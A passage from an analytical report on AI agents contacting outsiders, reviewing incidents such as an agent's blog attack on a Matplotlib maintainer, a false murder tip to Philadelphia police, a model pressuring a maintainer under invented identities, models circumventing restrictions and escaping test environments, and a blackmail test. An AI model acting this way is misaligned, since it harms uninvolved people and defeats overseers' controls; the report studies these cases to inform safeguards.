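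Binksmith wanted the agents to have email accounts for real-world tasks such as running a merchandise store and organising in-person events. He also thinks it is "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals, a remark that Hawking quotes with some sarcasm in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*.

A person who rewrote the agents' messages would make that observation less useful, because the result would be partly the person's work. Binksmith recalls in *How the AI Village works* that until August 2025 any viewer could write in the agents' group chat, and that people helped the agents, sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them. Sage closed the chat to outsiders so that it could be confident the agents' strategies were their own. Its staff now usually send one to four steering messages a week.

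A ban on email may also push agents toward other routes, such as the outside webmail that worried Willison. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a summary that a language model wrote for the site hosting AI Village, records a milder example. After Binksmith barred unsolicited email on 26 December, the agents began preparing contributions to open-source projects, and he had to bar those too, 37 minutes after the first ban.

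The episode shows the weakness of banning one channel while leaving the goal in place. The agents still had to perform acts of kindness for people, and code contributions were the next available way to do that. Moving from email to code would have changed who had to deal with the agents without making the contact any more welcome. According to the summary, the agents stopped both times, so the episode doesn't show that bans fail.

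### A bot that identifies itself

People who favour labelled agents also complain that websites give operators little reason to use labels. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published by the security expert Bruce Schneier in September 2026, includes a letter from a sender who claimed to be an autonomous Claude agent with 24 hours to earn a few dollars. The sender, whose rules included never claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked, complained that "there is no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled." Websites refuse programs that identify themselves as AI just as they refuse those that don't.

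The letter's complaint is that a website that turns away every bot it recognises gives bots an incentive to hide, because a bot that announces itself is certain to fail while one that hides has some chance of getting through. Over time the bots that remain will tend to be the ones that hide, which makes the website's problem harder to see. The letter names no owner, and Schneier answered "Possibly" when a reader suggested that a person might be posing as an autonomous agent, but the reasoning holds no matter who wrote the letter.

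Labelled agents do have some channels. Shapira and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social platform only for AI agents, which registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI Village agent, posted a charity appeal, naming the organisation that runs it, on what appears to be a part of the Effective Altruism Forum set aside for bots. Neither is much use to an agent that needs an answer from a supplier.

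Websites can also have good reasons to refuse a bot that identifies itself as one. A label wouldn't make an agent's contribution to Matplotlib any quicker to review. A website that admitted only some agents would need more information than a label provides. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes "autonomy certificates", which an independent body would issue to an agent's developer to describe how the agent behaves. NIST, the American standards agency, has made agent identity and authorisation priorities in an initiative it announced in February 2026. If websites accepted such credentials and limited how much each holder could post, operators would have a reason to identify their agents.

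Damien Charlotin, commenting under Schneier's post, makes a different argument for open channels. He thinks agents should sometimes contact third parties, for example to report wrongdoing or obtain legal advice. In private use, an operator who approves every message can block a report about the operator. But the false murder tip in Philadelphia came from an agent with this kind of freedom. Charlotin proposes building institutions to receive such contacts, much as societies have done for human employees. That seems more promising than leaving each agent to choose a police form, although the people running these institutions would still have to sort true reports from false ones.

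### What a label leaves out

The recipients of AI Village's emails had not agreed to take part in anything. The email to Pike was labeled as coming from an AI, but that did not make it more welcome. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, answered his with one word, "Stop." An email has already interrupted someone by the time they read its label. Labels work better on a blog or forum, where people can see what they are about to read and leave.

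A label also doesn't make a message true. It may prompt the reader to be careful, but it doesn't show which sentence is wrong, and the reader has to do the checking that the sender skipped.

Some people do welcome these messages. Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* reports that Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, received an email about one of his papers from an agent that introduced itself as a language model. He found the email sophisticated and replied. The same agent wrote to researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who did not reply. After Shevlin posted about the exchange, more agents wrote to him, and he expects he might eventually need an agent of his own to filter such mail.

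The email had a label, but for most of a month nobody publicly took responsibility for it. Then Alexander Yue, a student at Stanford, said he was behind the agent. He thinks an error probably kept the agent from reading Shevlin's reply. Nothing serious went wrong, but a recipient with a complaint would have had nobody to send it to. Supporters of labelled agents ask for both a label and an owner, and the label is much easier to supply.

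Sage has since accepted part of the objection. Its agents now need approval before they contact real people or post on websites meant for humans. They submit the recipient and the content, and Binksmith says staff approve a request if the message should "provide substantial value to the human recipient". Sage introduced the system because the agents often overestimated how much people would value their messages, or didn't consider it at all. The agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first or to message other AI agents.

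This is also a system of tiered permission, and contacting strangers falls in the strictest tier. It weakens the claim that realistic research needs unreviewed contact with the public, since Sage continues its research while requiring approvals. But the limit is only an instruction, so an agent could ignore a refusal and send the message anyway.

### Four questions that divide the views

Nobody can choose between private use, automatic checks and labelled agents on principle alone. The choice depends mostly on the answers to four questions.

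1. What do agents do with open channels? If they mostly send harmless notes that people can delete, a label and an owner may be enough. If they often publish confidential material or report innocent people to the police, an apology from the owner comes too late.
2. Does private use hold? Even if an agent can't contact outsiders, its text may reach them by another route. If agents regularly find ways out, fixed limits in software deserve more of the effort than rules about who presses "send".
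3. Do reviewers catch errors? If they do, the delay is often worth it. If they approve nearly everything without reading, an automatic check with a known error rate could be safer than a person, and asking less often could make the remaining human decisions better.
4. Who answers for harm? Labelled agents need an owner whom an injured person can find and who can put things right. With a human intermediary, responsibility could fall on someone who never read the message, and with an automatic check, on the user who chose the settings or the company that wrote the rules.

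## What agents did when they could reach the public directly

Since 2025, several agents have been able to reach the public directly. Some were part of experiments that anyone could watch, some were models being tested by a company or a government body, and a few were doing ordinary work for a user. The setting affects how much each case proves, because a tester may switch off a model's safeguards or give it a strange goal, which most users wouldn't do.

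### AI Village's emails

In the autumn of 2025, AI Village's agents had email accounts and two goals, first to reduce global poverty and then to create a popular puzzle game. Neither goal mentioned email, but writing to people is an obvious way to find users and publicity. Over two weeks, the agents sent charities and games journalists about 300 emails, most of them inaccurate.

Many of the emails never reached anyone because the agents had also invented the addresses, so probably well under 300 people read a false claim. This was luck, since an agent that exaggerated just as much but looked up real addresses would have misled more people.

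Sage published these findings in November and let the agents keep their email accounts. In December it told them to perform random acts of kindness, and their emails went wrong in a different way. One email went to The Carpentries, the teaching organisation that bars contributions by agents. It thanked the organisation for its open training, gave AI Village's web address, and had "no reply needed" in the subject line. A screenshot that Willison reproduces shows the agent GPT-5.2 in Gmail after sending the email, about to open the message header to confirm the recipient's address.

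This email is much better than the ones from the autumn, because the agent took some care over the address and told the recipient not to bother answering. It was still unsolicited, though, and somebody had to open it to find that out. Besides the interruption, Pike objected to the trillions spent on AI equipment and to having a machine thank him for "striving for simpler software," according to Gizmodo.

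An automatic check of each claim against its source might have stopped many of the autumn emails but hardly any of the December ones. A person who asked whether the recipient would want the message could have stopped both. The November findings alone had not led Sage to close the channel. It introduced its ban, and then its approval system, after the December complaints.

### An agent that attacked a maintainer

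The agent MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run an agent on their own computer. Its operator assigned it to contribute to scientific software, using a GitHub account to submit code and a blog to write about its work. In February 2026 it submitted a small performance improvement to Matplotlib for a task labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh closed the contribution because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers.

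The agent answered with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh (Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words long and accused him by name of prejudice. Shambaugh said it used the language of oppression, according to PC Gamer.

The agent had a poor case. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and had spent longer describing and measuring it for newcomers than writing the code would have taken. The maintainers later decided it was too fragile and depended too much on the particular machine, so they would not have accepted it from anybody.

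Readers of the blog post knew none of this. In a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The estimate is his own impression of comments about him, not a survey. Still, people who read only the accusation plausibly found it persuasive, since checking it meant reading a technical discussion on another site.

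Shambaugh was also unusually well placed to defend himself. He recognised at once that the author was an AI agent, so he did not have to worry that an obsessive person wished him harm, and he could spend hours that day writing a reply. Even so, Ars Technica published a second set of false statements about him in a news article about the affair, which it later retracted. Most people an agent might attack would have less time and technical knowledge.

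### Did anyone order the attack?

At first nobody knew whether the agent's operator had asked for the post. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub, and a later instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports the result. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours into that period.

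Shambaugh considers the agent's 59 hours of activity good evidence that it was acting autonomously. The activity does show that software did most of the work, because no person stays at a keyboard that long. But an operator could have typed an instruction in a minute, and the activity record would look much the same with or without it.

Shambaugh also thinks it matters less than people suppose whether the operator ordered the post, because he finds both possibilities alarming. If the operator ordered it, one person with a hundred agents can harass thousands of people anonymously. If nobody did, the software responded to a person in its way by attacking him. A commenter on his blog replied that the difference matters a great deal, because people who misuse agents benefit when everyone else treats the result as an innocent malfunction.

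The reader seems to be right, at least about human intermediaries, who protect strangers only if they are willing to. Requiring the operator's approval before publication would probably have prevented the attack on Shambaugh, unless the operator wanted to punish him and would have approved the post anyway.

The operator later came forward anonymously and, according to a copy of Shambaugh's fourth post on Longterm Wiki, described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran in a sandbox and had its own accounts. This kept the operator's personal data from leaking but did not protect Shambaugh, since the agent could still post to GitHub and its blog. The operator had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did, which meant that a company looking for misuse would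 have found only part of the agent's activity.

The operator told Shambaugh that they gave the agent very little day-to-day guidance, did not tell it to attack him, and did not read the post before it appeared. The agent's personality file, a document of standing instructions that an OpenClaw agent can also edit, included advice not to back down when it was right. The operator is anonymous and has an obvious reason to deny ordering an attack, so the denial deserves some caution. Their admission that they did not read the post is easier to believe because it reflects poorly on them.

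The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack, without explaining why, and it kept submitting code to other projects and writing on its blog. In one comment, the agent mentioned new guidance to work out problems with maintainers and stop wasting effort on arguments. It also claimed in that comment that it had deployed itself, so the comment isn't reliable evidence of what the operator did. If the guidance was real, the correction was a sentence in the agent's instructions, and its accounts stayed open.

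### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test on randomly selected web pages. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models, had to make up example tasks for each page and then carry them out, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). One of the pages described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police.

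The model filled in the form. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", and placed this person near a street named on the page. Southern points out that the page had not described a suspect. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text, not trying to deceive anyone. The blank fields fit that explanation, since a request for a call is useless without a telephone number. But the police couldn't have seen the instructions behind the tip, and it would have looked to them like it came from a nervous witness who wanted to stay anonymous.

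A spam filter caught the model's false homicide tip before any investigator saw it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. Company representatives met police officials on 8 October, and both sides made the incident public on 9 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. If the filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent up to ten weeks on a false lead before Anthropic noticed.

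Anthropic found the tip only because it reviewed old transcripts. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company began this review in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one was reading the transcript when the model submitted the tip, and the police had no reason to tell Anthropic about a spam message.

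### A list of prohibitions

Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) reproduces the news agency AFP's summary of the test's rules, which listed five things the model was never to do.

| What the instructions barred | Did the tip break the rule? |
|---|---|
| Logging in | No, the form was open to anyone |
| Creating accounts | No, the form did not require one |
| Entering personal data | No, the model left the name and contact fields blank |
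| Making purchases | No |
| Submitting anything destructive | Arguably, since the tip could not damage the website but could mislead a murder inquiry |

The list was probably meant to prevent harm to accounts, money and websites. The tip threatened none of these, but a person might read it and believe it, and only the word "destructive" could have covered that risk. To apply the word correctly, the model would have had to consider what police do with a witness statement, as well as whether the form would accept one.

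One of the rules, a reasonable ban on entering personal data, may have made the tip worse by giving the model a reason to leave the contact fields empty, so that the false statement was also anonymous. If the form had contained an Anthropic email address, the police could have asked about the tip in July.

Anthropic could close this particular gap by adding "do not submit forms" to the list, but a model could still contact a stranger through a live chat window, a comment box or a button that asks a business to call back. The next random page might have one of these, and most people would not call them forms.

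A clear instruction to stop doesn't always work either. In a different evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Southern also describes an unreleased research model that was supposed to use a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, it filled in and submitted the real one. Real offices received forms in both cases, and a practice copy protects them only if the agent can't reach the real form.

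Anthropic's report of 9 October included other cases in which its models bypassed technical restrictions to reach data or tools. The company describes most of the incidents as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. It is changing its training to make this less likely. The Philadelphia tip doesn't fit this description very well, because the model completed its task through an open form and nothing had blocked it. Training a model to accept restrictions gives little protection in such cases.

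The changes to Anthropic's testing seem more likely to help. The company ended the process that produced the tip and told the police it had added a further validation step for future tests. It stopped running some public evaluations and moved others to offline copies of websites. It restricted what models can do with its tool for fetching web pages and built software to detect and block similar behaviour. It also cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, extending an earlier, narrower cutoff.

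The last measure is the strongest because nobody has to predict which button a model will press, but an offline copy will not behave exactly like the live website that users' agents will encounter. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these incidents minimal, and much less serious than that of the security incidents it had disclosed in July and September. Federal officials were more concerned, and The Indian Express quotes a Federal Trade Commission spokesman who wrote that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and that this was "not optional".

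### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in July 2026 while evaluating the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards and that the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In three other incidents that Anthropic disclosed at about the same time, a misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access by mistake.

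The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs with internet access. In one case, the model pressured the real maintainer of a software project by writing to them under invented identities.

Agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, statistical uncertainty would put the underlying rate for this test between about 4% and 14%. The affected runs averaged nearly two unsanctioned actions each, which suggests that a run that had gone wrong once often went wrong again. A supervisor would therefore have good reason to stop such a run at the first unsanctioned action rather than note it and let the run finish.

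Like Pike, the maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test. The invented identities make this case worse than a thank-you email, and in one way worse than MJ Rathbun's attack. Shambaugh could see that he was dealing with one account run by an agent, but a volunteer who hears from several apparently separate people may conclude that many users want the same thing. A rule requiring agents to label themselves would need software to enforce it here, because a model that is already inventing people may not add an honest label.

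The case also shows that permission for "internet access" leaves much of what a model may do online unspecified. The institute had decided that the model could go online, but had not agreed that it could write to strangers. A browser or network connection allows a model both to read a maintainer's documentation and to send the maintainer a message, so the institute would have needed a separate restriction on outgoing communication.

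Anthropic responded to this incident and its own with new software that blocks such behaviour and alerts a person. It also halted some work while it made the changes. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company reassigned some teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous roles.

### Tests in which nothing got out

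Some agents have tried to contact outsiders, or spread false claims, in settings where the message could do little damage. Claudius was a version of Claude that Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs set up to run a small vending business. In a simulation before the real shop opened, Claudius went ten days without a sale and decided to close the business. It then noticed that it was still being charged a daily fee of two dollars, and drafted an urgent email to the FBI's cybercrime division to report a financial crime. CBS's *60 Minutes* reported the incident in November 2025 and said the email was never sent.

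Claudius and the model in Philadelphia each wrote to the police about a crime without any basis. One message stayed inside a simulation, and the other went to a real police website because the form worked. The comparison supports the simplest argument for private use, that an agent with no working way to contact outsiders does little harm.

Claudius had some reason to suspect fraud, since a charge on a closed business can look fraudulent. A person reading the draft could have seen within seconds that the charge was an ordinary fee. Human review should catch this kind of error easily, because the claim is dramatic, the recipient is unusual and the evidence is on the same screen.

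The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could write to one another as well as to people. The researchers sometimes interacted with them normally and sometimes tried to make them fail, and reported eleven case studies. In one, agents passed libellous claims to other agents. A false accusation can therefore spread without any human repeating it, and the agent that receives it may treat it as a report from a colleague. Requiring approval for messages to people would not catch this if agents could write to each other freely, as AI Village's agents still can.

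In several of the case studies, agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, which is the danger Fowler saw in email agents. An owner who gave good instructions may still find a message in the outbox that somebody else requested.

Another agent, by contrast, disabled its email client altogether because it faced a conflict about keeping something confidential and had no tool for deleting emails. It did not properly check whether the sensitive information was gone. Its owner lost a working email account and may not have gained any confidentiality. Agents can misjudge when to close a channel as well as when to use one, which is a reason to leave that decision to the operator.

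The researchers were looking for failures. Their eleven cases show that these failures are possible with the agents and tools they used, but not how often an office worker with a similar agent would run into them.

### Ordinary use

There is much less evidence about agents doing everyday work. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted by NDTV, the model had sent unauthorised emails "in some rare instances". Southern describes a case in which an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for work and the model took data from a state agency's database without paying the usual fee. Although this was not a test, a researcher at an AI company using one of its most capable models is not a typical user.

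"Rare" could mean one email in a thousand or one in a million, a difference that matters to an office sending 10,000 emails a month. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's documentation, lists some figures that Anthropic published for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Software that reviews the model's activity afterwards detected it circumventing a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%.

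A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one task. Fewer than 0.01% means fewer than one in 10,000. Suppose an agent needs 200 completions to finish a task, and that exactly one completion in 10,000 is bad, with the bad ones spread evenly. The chance that a task contains at least one is then

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200 ≈ 2%

So even a rate of 0.01% per response could affect one task in 50. The true share could be far lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and bad completions probably cluster in a few difficult tasks. It could also be higher, because the monitoring counts only what it detects. Neither figure measures messages to outsiders. Circumventing a restriction often involves no third party, and the Philadelphia tip reached a third party without circumventing any restriction.

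In one of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, the model learned from fictional emails that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. NDTV reports that it resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. This figure doesn't show how often agents with email accounts blackmail their users, because the testers invented the engineer and wrote a situation in which blackmail was an obvious option.

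The notes on Mythos Preview describe a set of programming tests in which the model took destructive actions in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for the older Opus 4.6. The testers had written the beginning of the model's response themselves, a technique called prefilling, which can start a model off in a bad direction to see whether it continues. The test is useful for comparing the two models, but users don't normally write a bad first step for an agent, so the percentages may not reflect how often either model acts destructively in ordinary use.

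### Why there is no everyday rate

The rate at which agents send things they should not is the number of times they did so divided by the number of times they had the opportunity. Most of these cases provide only the first number, or provide both for conditions that few users would create.

| Case | Setting | What anyone counted | What a rate would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village, autumn 2025 | Public experiment | About 300 emails, most with false statements | Emails that agents write for users with ordinary requests |
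| MJ Rathbun | One person's experiment | One attack | The number of similar agents that had code refused and did nothing |
| Philadelphia tip | Company test | One false tip | The number of pages with forms that the model visited |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Government test | 10 of 122 runs | Runs with normal safeguards and everyday tasks |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Laboratory study | Eleven case studies | A sample that nobody selected for failure |
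| Claude Opus 4.6 | Company reporting on its model | "Rare instances" of unauthorised email | The number of emails, and how many the user had wanted |

The MJ Rathbun case shows why it is hard to tell how common such attacks are. Open-source maintainers often close agents' contributions, and if attacks like this one were common, Shambaugh would not have been able to call his the first. But he also had a blog, explained what had happened well, and had reporters' attention. A maintainer of a small project who received an insulting comment from an agent might not tell anyone.

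Tests without safeguards and stories that spread because they are strange probably make agents look worse than the ones most people use. But the evidence also misses cases, because many unwanted messages leave no trace that anyone would connect with an agent. The police filed the Philadelphia tip as spam and would never have known where it came from. It became public because Anthropic reread its own transcripts. A small business running an agent overnight probably does not keep transcripts, let alone reread them.

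AI companies could measure this better than anyone else. With users' permission, they could take a random sample of the messages that agents sent to outsiders during ordinary use and have people check whether the user had authorised each message, whether it was true, and whether the recipient had any reason to expect it. A thousand messages would be enough to distinguish a problem that affects one in 20 from one that affects one in 500, but might not include even one rare disaster, such as a false murder tip.

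## Whether keeping an agent private keeps its effects private

"Private" can describe four different restrictions on an agent, and an operator who has imposed one may wrongly assume that the other three are also in place. Keeping agents private seems an obvious remedy because every agent that reached a stranger in these cases had a working channel.

### Four meanings of "private"

The word "private" can refer to who may use a model, what networks it can reach, who sees its output, or what people may do with that output. A system can be private in one of these ways and open in another.

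Some of OpenAI's models are available only to its staff. But employees may give such a model access to the wider internet for their work, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's safety policy. The model may then be able to contact outsiders, even though they can't start a conversation with it.

A model that runs without a network can also be available to everyone. OpenAI (2024), in a comment to a US government agency, notes that people can run openly released models on their own devices. Disconnecting a laptop from the internet stops the model on it from emailing anyone, but doesn't limit who else downloads the model or what they ask it.

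Anyone who signs up for an ordinary chatbot can use it, but customers normally don't see each other's answers. If the chatbot tells a user something false about a neighbour, the claim stays in that chat until the user repeats it.

Restrictions on what people do with the output are the hardest to build into software. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* describes a court filing about an AI tool meant only for OpenAI's employees. The filing alleges that an engineer used it to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to work out which executives would probably meet Saudi ministers. The allegation is unproven, but if it is true, the tool answered an authorised user inside the company, and the problem was how he intended to use the answers.

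Private use limits the network and the readers, but it leaves those readers free to do as they like with what they have read.

### A result for Slack only

The contest entry that OpenAI described in July 2026 came from a model that only a limited group of employees could use. Entrants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model had found a better schedule for shrinking the adjustments made to the small model toward the end of training.

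OpenAI told the model to post results only to Slack, but the model got past a restriction on outside access to open the pull request required to enter the contest. The word "only" made OpenAI's instruction incompatible with the contest's rules. If OpenAI had just written "post your results to Slack", the model could have done both without disobeying that instruction. OpenAI's instruction should have taken priority because OpenAI was running the model. The contest's organisers could set out how entrants should submit results, but they couldn't give anyone permission to publish a result that belonged to OpenAI.

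A model could still plausibly get this wrong. It was working on the contest's problem, and following a project's instructions is usually part of doing the job properly. Here it had to follow the instructions for training and measuring the small model but disregard those about where to send the result.

The same conflict can arise whenever a private agent works with public material. Software projects ask people to report bugs, scientific papers give an address for writing to the authors, and many websites have a contact form on every page. An operator can have the agent treat these invitations as untrusted text, as OpenAI advises developers to do, and use permissions as a backup. This is simpler than trying to remove every invitation from what the agent reads, which would probably miss some.

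OpenAI's earlier models had given up on the pull request when they couldn't get past the restriction. This suggests that they had also meant to submit one, so the conflict probably already existed, but nobody had much reason to notice it while the restriction held. The company's results had stayed private partly because its earlier models gave up easily, and a more persistent model removed that protection.

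Closing the pull request did not stop other contestants from using the idea. Six later records cite it, ranging from 3,030 training steps down to 2,890, as contestants built on the model's work and then on each other's.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model because of this and similar incidents. It added the memory training and the monitor, turned the incidents into new tests, and made it easier for employees to inspect what the model had done. It then restored access for limited internal use, with continued monitoring.

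The company reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after access returned, though that is a short record. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's three stages

After that attack, OpenAI changed what its models can reach during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's development and use into three stages. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

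| Stage | Who uses the model | What the model may reach |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, who train, test and use it in sandboxes | No live internet during the training of OpenAI's most advanced models |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | The wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, if employees allow it |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI | Whatever the product allows; the coding agent Codex, for example, can work on a customer's own computer |

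The number of possible users grows at each stage, but the model's reach doesn't grow in the same way. Its reach changes most when it leaves research and employees begin to use it for their work. It may then have access to the company's code and internal systems, which an outside customer's chatbot would not have, so a model with few users can still have a great deal of access.

OpenAI also relies on different protections as a model moves through the stages. In research it depends heavily on the sandbox, because it can't yet be confident of how the model will behave. In internal deployment it depends more on the model's training and on controls in the surrounding software. IT之家 lists data leaks and the sending of sensitive information to unauthorised destinations among the company's main concerns at this stage. Both can happen even if no customer has access to the model.

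The rule against live internet access in training is the clearest of these limits. A contest entry like the one in July would now presumably fall under the research stage, with no access to a public repository. But the rule depends on the software that enforces it. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access despite the restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

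### The case for holding a strong model back

Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon shows a benefit of limiting who uses a model. On 30 September 2026, Google gave Argon only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to keep it away from hackers, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google said these testers found a flaw that exposed sensitive personal information in software used by hospitals around the world. Other advanced models had missed it. If Google had released Argon to everyone that day, hackers could have used it to look for the same flaw.

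Thirteen days later, Google opened Argon to developers and to subscribers, whose plans start at $20 a month in the US, as Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports. A version with specialised cybersecurity skills is still limited to vetted defenders, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*. The limited release gave defenders a head start, a more modest aim than keeping the model private permanently.

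In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with smaller versions, because it worried that people would use the model to write phishing emails. It saw no significant misuse and then published the full model. It kept the next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and sold access, partly so that it could change the terms if harmful uses appeared. OpenAI pointed out that a developer cannot do this after publishing a model for download.

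Nobody can recall text that has already left a conversation with an agent. In June 2026, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to some of its released models. The suspension could stop new conversations, but it couldn't retrieve an email that somebody had copied from an old one.

Some employees of AI companies want more than a delay. In November 2026, Axios reported a debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic over whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says the report drew on more than two dozen sources. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions a compromise in which outsiders could use advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. The sources are anonymous and too few to show how common these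 views are at either company.

They worry mainly about the models themselves. They say that training can teach a model to get around its safeguards, and that some of the most advanced models give misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, keeping the models internal is an odd remedy, because the models' only users would then be the employees they might mislead.

### "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe"

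According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn ...*, an Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This view is convenient for Anthropic, which earns money from releasing models, although the spokesperson added that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

Events in 2026 support what the spokesperson said. Hugging Face was attacked during an internal test, and the incidents in Anthropic's October report came largely from the company's own testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for models at its highest level of risk, "irrespective of deployment plans". In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.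 *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), by AISI, the British institute that tested Mythos 5, also finds that risks now emerge during development.

But a limited release can be worthwhile even if the spokesperson is right, because restricting who can use a model can greatly reduce deliberate misuse. Google needed to believe only that fewer people would be able to misuse Argon, not that it was safe inside the company. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in 100,000 would use a model to attack a hospital. Ten million customers would include about 100 such people, while 5,000 employees would probably include none.

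The same restriction protects much less against an agent that exceeds its scope while an honest employee is using it. With fewer users, the agent will probably get fewer tasks and have fewer chances to go wrong, but each task may come with more access. The employee who asked for a result in Slack had no bad intentions, but the result still became public.

Permanent internal use would also limit outside scrutiny in a way that a short delay doesn't. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages partly to give people time to study the models and discuss their effects. If a company never releases a model, outsiders can examine it only by invitation, and the people best placed to find its faults work for that company.

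### How effects leave without a network

A company could cut a model's network connection and let a few employees read its answers on a screen. The model then couldn't contact outsiders directly, but its work could still affect them, because employees can quote its text, ship its code and act on its advice.

AI companies deliberately publicize results from their private models. OpenAI announced that the model behind the contest entry had disproved a conjecture in geometry. Only some of its employees could use the model at the time. Daily Sabah mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased Claude, and hundreds of problems for which an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs.

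Mathematicians can check a published proof without using the model. Other text is harder to check once someone quotes it. If an analyst copies a private model's market estimate into a report for a client, the client sees the figure but not the conversation it came from, which may have included a warning that it was a rough guess.

Code can affect many more people, because it keeps running after the model finishes writing it. Google says thousands of its employees have used Argon internally, including to improve YouTube's comment system, according to RTTNews' *Google Begins Gemini 4 Argon Rollout With Access Limited To Paying Users* (2026). Someone who comments on a video may be using software that Argon helped improve without ever opening Argon.

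A program also runs with its own permissions, which can be much broader than those of the model that wrote it. Suppose an agent without a network connection writes a program to remind a dentist's patients about tomorrow's appointments. By mistake, the code selects everyone who has ever been a patient. This does no harm on the agent's computer, which can't send email, but once somebody installs the program on the dentist's server, it emails thousands of people.

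The amount of such code is growing. Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon with focus on coding* (2026) reports that Google's engineering teams submitted over 35% more agent-based code after they began using Argon, and that rollbacks, in which a team withdraws a change, fell by nearly a third. These are Google's own figures, and they are encouraging, but a team can withdraw a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault.

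Of the ways a private agent can affect outsiders, advice leaves the fewest traces. A manager might ask a private assistant which of two suppliers to drop, and then drop the one it names. The supplier loses a contract but receives no text from the model, so there is nothing to label. An automatic check of outgoing mail would find only a letter that the manager wrote.

Advice can also help people who never see it. Argon had few early testers, but if somebody repairs the hospital software because of what they found, patients in many countries will benefit. Companies run private models because they want effects like this, so blocking every route to the outside would defeat the purpose.

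Cutting off a model's network access ensures that its work passes through a person, at least at first. This keeps some advantages of a human intermediary, such as lower volume and time to reconsider. But an engineer who installs a program, or a manager who chooses a supplier, may not realize they are passing on a model's output, and so may not check it as they would a letter.

A private model's output can also reach outsiders through another agent. If an employee saves the model's notes in a shared folder, and a connected agent uses that folder to answer customers, the agent can include the notes in an email that no person has read. To keep a model's output private, a company has to restrict every program that can read the output.

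### An assistant that only reads and drafts

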